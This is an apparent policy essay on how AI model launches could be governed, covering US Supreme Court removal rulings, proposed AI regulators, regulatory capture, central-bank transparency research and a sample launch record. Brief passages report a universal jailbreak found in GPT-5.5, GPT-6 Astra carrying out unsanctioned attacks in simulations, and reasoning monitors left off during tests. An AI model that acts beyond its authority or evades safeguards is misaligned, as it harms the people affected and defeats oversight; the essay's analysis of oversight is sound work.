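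The justices upheld this by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. They classed three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, enforcing them through its own proceedings, and suing companies on behalf of the United States. An AI regulator would need at least some of these powers. A president could therefore dismiss its head for blocking a favoured company's model, or for refusing to block a critic's model.

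On the same day, the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), upheld the rule that a president may dismiss Federal Reserve governors only for cause. It relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Presidents did not control either bank, and appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, for example. The justices concluded that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

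Under the ruling, a president must have a substantial reason for dismissing a governor, and must give notice and a chance to respond. The reason must show that the governor is unfit for the job, and not be an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement. Without this rule, the justices wrote, governors would vote knowing that any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal. The same reasoning would apply to an official voting on whether to allow a launch.

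The justices described an early commitment device. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it realised it had to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to someone else. Congress could make a similar argument for tying its hands on AI, but an AI regulator would have no direct precedent from 1791. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that future exceptions may depend on a precedent from the founding era.

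Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* argues that the historical argument is superficial and that the majority really made a policy judgement that presidential control of monetary policy would do too much harm. If so, a future majority could make the same judgement about AI, but Congress can't count on it. Congress also couldn't safely give the job to the Federal Reserve. Brookings quotes a footnote in which Chief Justice Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The power to approve AI models would almost certainly be one of these.

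*Slaughter* left more room for bodies that only investigate and inform. The justices noted that such powers may merely help Congress legislate, and they declined to define the limits of executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect a body's members from removal if the body only tests models and publishes the results, but not if it could also stop a launch.

### Can Congress make dismissal less useful?

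Congress can still shape how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options, including requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but warns that such requirements could make an agency slow or unable to act.

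The effect of dismissing an AI safety agency's commissioners would depend on whether developers need the agency's approval to launch a model. Suppose Congress bans the launch of certain powerful models unless four out of five commissioners approve, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the president's party. If the president dismissed the other two, the remaining three could not approve a launch until the Senate confirmed a replacement, so the dismissals would delay any launch the president wanted. But if launches were legal unless four commissioners objected, the remaining three could not block one.

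A ban that applies until the commission approves a launch would still leave companies exposed to a hostile president, who could stop all launches by dismissing most of the commissioners. The president might hesitate to do this because it would hurt friendly companies too. Congress would have to specify how many votes an approval requires. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), many agencies designed by Congress to be bipartisan now have only one or two commissioners, all from the same party.

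The Senate can provide some protection by refusing to confirm a president's nominees. For example, Brookings notes that the Justice Department ended a criminal investigation of Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican on the Senate Banking Committee would not advance the nomination of his successor, Kevin Warsh, until it did. Good Authority argues that the Fed's autonomy depends on political support from legislators, investors and judges. A new AI agency would start without most of these allies.

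### The government can already stop a launch

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies objected that the government's demands were excessive for the safety issues officials had identified, according to Claims Journal.

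The government may have been right about the danger, and it acted much faster than a new agency could have. But this was discretion in the economists' sense. Officials decided what to require after the models existed, so neither company could have known in advance which test it had to pass. Officials could also use export controls to punish a company for criticising the president, or lift them because a foreign rival had caught up, and outsiders would struggle to tell the real reason.

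Trump signed an executive order in June that outlined a voluntary review system. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government was negotiating release standards with developers by early July. Published standards would make the government's decisions more predictable. But a company can't treat a review as fully voluntary if it knows officials may respond to a refusal with export controls.

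### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute resembles the body of public advisers that Tucker prefers when expertise is the only reason to delegate. It belongs to a government department and has no legal power to block a launch. Gadinis reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a universal jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request) and published the result. According to Jackson, the institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

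These findings can embarrass a developer or persuade a minister to act, but the institute can't require a fix. It also depends on developers to let it test their unreleased models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that outside evaluators generally get access at a company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has much stronger legal powers behind it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need its approval before a launch, so its strongest powers apply mainly after a model is in use. Withdrawal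 may come too late if the developer has already published the weights.

The office is not independent in Tucker's sense either, because its staff work for commissioners who also want a successful European AI industry. A regulator can have power both before and after a launch. Rost explains that the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, authorises medical devices before companies may sell them and can withdraw that authorisation later. But most AI devices it has authorised are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess, whereas the newest general-purpose models are much harder to assess.

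### Who would pay the regulator, and who would choose it?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, officials may rely on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them daily and rarely from the public. An AI authority would be vulnerable because few companies can build the most advanced models, and those companies employ many of the best experts. After *Slaughter*, an American authority could also come under the president's control, and protecting it from either the industry or the president may expose it to the other.

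*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a five-member federal commission with powers to investigate, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. He favors independence in principle but thinks the Constitution probably doesn't allow it. As a substitute, the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce this promise but thinks it could still be important. It would make a dismissal more politically damaging, but a president would be most tempted to break it when a launch mattered most, which is the problem the commission is supposed to solve.

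The Treasury has worked on a different approach, an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body that brokers fund, and its authority comes from the SEC. Under the plan reported in July, the AI regulator would also have answered to the SEC, but Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the officials supervising the regulator at will in either case, even if its staff were private employees.

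Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal in July 2026. Developers would submit models to an outside body up to 30 days before release, and technical experts would test them for dangerous abilities in biology, cyberattacks and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. AI companies would fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, praised the plan. They may want protection from a race that none of them can stop alone, or they may expect a lot of influence over a body they fund.

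The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to how credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public governors than industry ones. But public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too, a problem the council calls "composition drift".

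The council would therefore let AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment, and not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. A compulsory levy would also be better than a fee for each test, because a company could not withhold it after an unwelcome result. Neither measure would stop examiners from hoping to work later for the companies they examine. Banning them from working for developers for, say, two years after they leave would help, but the authority would have to pay enough for people to accept the ban.

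Gadinis prefers a private board that writes safety standards, with separate auditors who check whether companies follow them. He bases this on international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write standards, and for 25 years it worked like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sat on the board, but no other power over it.

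A president can't dismiss the members of a private body like the International Accounting Standards Board, because they don't work for the government. More than 140 jurisdictions require the board's standards, so no single government can easily loosen them, although the United States has never adopted them. But the board took decades to become independent, and did so only under pressure from the SEC. If an AI standards board needed similar pressure, a president could decide whether federal regulators applied it. The board also couldn't stop a launch unless a law, a regulator or major customers required developers to meet its standards.

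Audits can fail even when the standards are good. Arthur Andersen audited Enron for years before the company collapsed in 2001, and also earned large consulting fees from it. Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to undergo annual audits by independent private auditors from 2028. If developers can replace their auditors, a strict one may lose the contract. A yearly audit would also influence a company's general practices more than any one launch.

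The table compares the designs. Several entries are uncertain because their supporters have not settled the details.

| Design | Who chooses its members? | Who pays? | Can it block a launch? | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The president, with Senate consent | Undecided, possibly AI companies | In an emergency; licensing is undecided | The president can dismiss members |
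| The Treasury's plan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The president can dismiss its supervisor |
| Hassabis's standards body | Unclear | AI companies | Perhaps, once its review is compulsory | Companies pay for it and employ many of the experts |
| Gadinis's standards board | A foundation, if it follows accounting, with a veto for regulators | The foundation | No | Auditors may want to keep their clients |
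| Illinois audits | Private auditors do the work | Probably the developer | No | Auditors may want to keep their clients |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | It can force a withdrawal but doesn't approve launches | The Commission also wants the industry to grow |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | The government | No | Developers can withhold access |

The American proposals had made little progress by early December 2026. Sanders's bill had not become law. Gadinis reports that Senator John Thune, the Republican majority leader, wants an office that can block a model's release, but its head would also work for the president. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body for AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort has stalled. The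 government still has the export controls it used in June.

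## Minutes, dissents and published reasons

Any safety authority strong enough to resist pressure is also hard to remove when it is wrong. Central banks have the same problem, and they try to make up for it by explaining themselves. Bailey (2026), in *The institutional form of independent central banks*, justifies giving an unelected institution so much power on the grounds that elected representatives granted it and can change the terms. But he thinks a central bank can't take its legitimacy for granted, because it has no deep social roots of its own. It has to explain its decisions clearly and answer to the House of Commons' Treasury Committee.

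Voters can't remove a central banker the way they can remove a government, with or without knowing its reasons, so they need another way to tell whether the bank is pursuing the goal it was given. Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, argues that an independent bank stays legitimate only if its mandate has clear boundaries and others can hold it to account. She thinks crises have blurred those boundaries by giving central banks more to do.

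An AI safety authority would presumably owe reasons to people on both sides of its decisions. If it approves a model, people who never chose to use the model bear some of the risk. If it blocks one, the company loses sales and some customers lose a useful tool.

### What central banks publish

Central banks give reasons in several forms, which let outsiders check different things.

| Form | Example | When it appears | What an outsider can check |
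|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Federal Reserve | Three weeks after the meeting | Which arguments the committee considered |
| Named votes | Bank of England | With the decision | Who was responsible, and whether a member is consistent |
| Transcripts | Federal Reserve | After five years | Who said what, and whether the minutes were fair |
| Testimony | Bank of England, to the Treasury Committee | At hearings through the year | Whether the reasons survive questioning |
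| Open letter | Bank of England | When inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point | Whether the Bank's explanation and timetable turn out to be right |

The open letter is the hardest of these to avoid. The Bank doesn't calculate inflation itself, so the Governor can't choose whether missing the target requires a letter. The Governor must also say in the letter when the Bank expects inflation to return to target, which gives outsiders a forecast to check later.

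Testimony can reveal what a written explanation leaves out. The Bank of England's website described two ways in which its bond purchases stimulate the economy. Lastra recounts that Lord Turner told a House of Lords committee in 2021 about a third, which is that the purchases make it easier for the government to run large deficits. The website's account may have been accurate, but it left out this effect, which is the most relevant to the Bank's independence.

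Some central banks deliberately publish less. The ECB has released accounts of its meetings since 2015, but doesn't say how each member voted. The usual justification is that a national governor whose vote was public would face pressure at home to vote in that country's interests. Publicity can therefore weaken a central bank's independence, even though it also helps hold the bank accountable.

Votes can also make a committee look much more united, and its chair less dominant, than they are. For *The FOMC* (2005), Meade read transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed's rate-setting body, from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman. Members formally dissented 7.5% of the time, but in discussion they disagreed about the interest rate roughly 30% of the time. The committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposal unchanged. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions*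 (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy has historically passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect.

### What happened when the Fed's words became public

The Fed had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* traces this discovery to pressure from apparent press leaks and a stream of letters from Congressman Henry Gonzalez. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag, and later did the same for new ones.

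Greenspan had opposed publication, telling Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) disagrees, but also quotes his warning that releasing transcripts would weaken the Fed's defences against political pressure.

Because the change surprised most members, economists could compare how they spoke before and after it. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) starts from a model in which members care what outsiders think of their ability, so they may keep quiet about a disagreement for fear of being the only one who turns out to be wrong. The paper tests this using Meade's record of what each member said from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to challenge Greenspan. Meade and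 Stasavage's 2004 working paper found an effect on opinions about both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy. Meade and Stasavage think publicity may have helped Greenspan's opinions dominate.

Comparing dissent before and after 1993 can mislead, because the economy also changed over those years. If there was less to disagree about afterward, members would have dissented less anyway. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, therefore also compared members with one another. They reasoned that newcomers have more to prove than colleagues with long careers at the Fed, so publicity should affect newcomers more. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession.

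They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after, and used software to sort the members' words into 40 topics. They also split each meeting into two parts. In the first, members presented views of the economy they had prepared in advance. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

After 1993, members used 53% more numbers in the prepared part of the meetings. In the policy discussion, they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so the meetings became more scripted.

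The comparison between members suggests that concern for reputation caused some of this. Hansen and colleagues measured how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993. By this measure, newcomers' use of numbers in the prepared part rose by 48%, and they raised a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, their statements fell by 34% and their questions by 52%, and their estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan rose by 3.5%.

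That last result is fragile, because it lost statistical significance when the software used 70 topics, and Hansen and colleagues found no significant effect when they applied their design to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent. The evidence that publicity made newcomers quieter is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more agreeable.

To weigh the extra preparation against the lost discussion, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members took up, much as a search engine ranks a page by the pages that link to it. Newcomers became more influential overall, and their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%, depending on the measure of similarity. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit from preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a chairman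 who talks about a newcomer's topic doesn't necessarily set a better interest rate.

### Moving the argument out of the room

Committee members who don't want to disagree in public can do so in private before the meeting. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three experts, some of whom judge the economy correctly while the rest guess. None of them knows which kind they are, but those who judge correctly always agree, so a committee that seems united looks competent.

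In this model, secrecy can distort decisions. Suppose that half of all experts are good judges, and that the committee should change the interest rate only if all three members favour it. An outsider who sees only the decision can infer from a change that all three agreed, and should think each member 64% likely to be a good judge, compared with 46% if the rate stays the same. Members who care about their reputations are therefore tempted to change the rate when only two of them favour it. By the same logic, a secretive safety committee that required unanimity for a launch would look more competent when it approved one, so a lone doubter might give way.

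If outsiders can read the discussion, members can't pretend that they agreed, so this temptation disappears. But they have a reason to settle their differences in an unrecorded meeting first. If everyone attends, publication achieves nothing. If only some do, they may decide without hearing what the others know, which in this model is typically worse than secrecy.

The Fed's voting record fits this account. Calomiris (2020) notes that between 1957 and 2013, the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks dissented 241 times and the governors in Washington 208 times, but from 1994 to 2013 the presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents. The governors work in the same buildings as the chair. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. Over the whole period, 78% of the presidents' dissents were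 for tighter policy, compared with 28% of the governors', so once the governors rarely dissented, the dissents on the public record were mainly for tighter policy.

Pre-meetings can't explain everything that changed, though. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan, their main results became stronger.

A safety committee could copy the part of the Fed's meetings that improved. Each member could write a short opinion on the test results before hearing anyone else's, and the chair could speak last. The committee could also keep a list of its members' private conversations with management in the two weeks before a vote.

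### What AI developers publish

The most common document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. Outsiders can learn a lot about the model from it, but usually much less about the launch decision, such as who made it or what would have changed their minds.

Anthropic's Risk Reports go further. According to Williams and Freund, the reports must appear every three to six months and cover all the company's public models, along with internal ones that pose significant extra risks. They assess the overall risk and how much of it Anthropic adds, and give the company's reasons for going ahead. In early 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that did this in a structured way. But two executives normally approve a report together, so there is no vote count to publish, and the public would not know if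 one had persuaded the other to drop an objection.

Readers also have to trust Anthropic's decisions about what to leave out. Its policy automatically requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers the redactions significant. The reviewer then judges whether the missing passages would change the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Williams and Freund say the company will be "grading its own homework" if there is no outside review.

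Anthropic staff with ordinary clearance can read the full reports and can report breaches of the policy anonymously. This is a useful check, because hundreds of people could notice if the public version gave a false impression. It is weaker than outside review, because they all work for the company and many own its shares.

State laws require some of the same information. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to say who approved a launch or whether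 anyone objected.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but as of September 2026 the company had published none of the committee's votes or reasons. The public knows about the committee's two requests for a delay only because its chair testified in a lawsuit. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority and to say whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract.

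OpenAI has promised an annual public report on its progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the company's restructuring. In September, with the report still unpublished, Not For Private Gain asked for the dates and circumstances of each delay, and for figures on the committee's staff and funding that outsiders could compare from year to year. A report that only described the committee's duties would add little, since California and Delaware have already published those.

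### A one-page launch record

A safety body could publish much more than this on a single page. The table shows a possible record for a hypothetical model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | May the company release Model X to all paying customers on 1 March? |
| Evidence | Outside testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 40 attempts. Nobody tested attacks in languages other than English. |
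| Decision | Release to 200 software maintainers on 1 March. Hold back the general release until the company fixes all three weaknesses. |
| Votes | Four for, one against |
| Dissent | "The testers had nine days and asked for twenty. I would have waited for them to finish." |
| Exceptions used | None |
| Review date | 1 June, or sooner if testers find a new weakness |

The evidence entry should list what nobody tested and which safeguards were switched off. For example, before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on the tests involved, though a reader of an ordinary list of safeguards might have assumed that it was.

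The dissenter should write the dissent, and the chair should not be allowed to edit it. A strict word limit would keep it readable. If the developer used no exceptions, it should write "none" in that entry, because a blank could also mean that it used one and didn't report it. If it wrote "none" and later turned out to have used one, it would have made a false statement that a regulator or court could act on.

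The committee should also write a record when it blocks or delays a launch. Otherwise outsiders would see only approvals and couldn't tell whether the committee refuses often or never.

Deciding whether to name the voters is harder. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more moderately. An employee on a safety committee has more to fear, because the company can dismiss them. But management will usually know how each member voted, so withholding names from the public doesn't protect dissenters from retaliation. Publishing the names might even help, since a company that dismissed someone soon after a public dissent would have to explain why. The company could therefore publish outside members' votes by name from the start, let employees choose whether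 to sign a dissent at the time, and publish all the names after two years.

### Protecting secrets

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A description of how testers got past a safeguard could help an attacker do the same, and a rival could learn from detailed test results how the company trained its model. But most of the record contains no such secrets, so the company could publish the decision, the vote and any exceptions on launch day and limit its redactions mainly to the evidence and the dissent.

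The full evidence could go immediately to a regulator and to outside reviewers with security clearance. The public could see the details of a weakness once the company had fixed it. Commercially sensitive results could be published when the model was a year old, because rivals would probably have overtaken it by then. Some findings about biological weapons may never be safe to publish. For those, a reviewer could sign a statement that the public summary is fair.

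The Fed's five-year delay in publishing meeting transcripts would be too long for most records of AI safety decisions. By then, several generations of models would have been replaced, and the people who approved a launch might have left the company. The delay suits a committee's discussions better than its reasons for a decision, because members can speak more freely if nobody outside will read their words for some time.

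Delayed publication gives a company time to rewrite the record after an accident. The company could guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full document on launch day. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would change the code. When the document was published, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the text was the original. California's law offers weaker protection. It requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years.

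### When outsiders can't judge the work

Publishing reasons helps only if somebody can tell good ones from bad. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because the people who delegate can monitor the body, assess its performance and take the power back. If the body understood far more than its overseers, they might be unable to use even a full explanation. People can sometimes rely on an expert's track record without following the reasoning, but Rost points out that they must still be able to evaluate that record. With AI safety, they would have few outcomes to evaluate.

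Rost writes about a future superintelligent system that holds public authority, where the gap would be enormous. A committee of human experts is much closer to a central bank, so applying Rost's argument here is an inference. But Rost also finds that safeguards that look independent can fail together if they all depend on the same ability to oversee, and this carries over well. A launch record, a parliamentary hearing and an annual audit look like three separate checks, but if nobody outside the company can interpret the test results, none of them will catch a bad decision.

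Outside experts can narrow the gap even if they know less than the developer, because checking a claim is often easier than producing it. If a company says its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, a skilled tester can try the attack without knowing how the company trained the model. A group can also notice more problems than any one expert. A biologist may see that a test measured the wrong skill, while a statistician sees that it had too few participants. Rost cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that diverse groups can reason better together than individual experts, however capable.

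Central banks already benefit from scrutiny by outside analysts. In New Zealand, the analysts whom Donald Brash had to convince had the same public statistics as the Reserve Bank, and their employers paid them to find its mistakes. AI safety has fewer such people outside the developers. A government could pay for more of them and give them access to the evidence, probably for very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

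Experts can't help much when they can't follow the evidence either. Developers increasingly use AI models to test other models and to read the output, because there are too many results for people to read. If a committee approved a launch because one model rated another safe, and no person could follow the reasoning, its members would be no better able than the public to check that rating, and they should say so in the entry for evidence.
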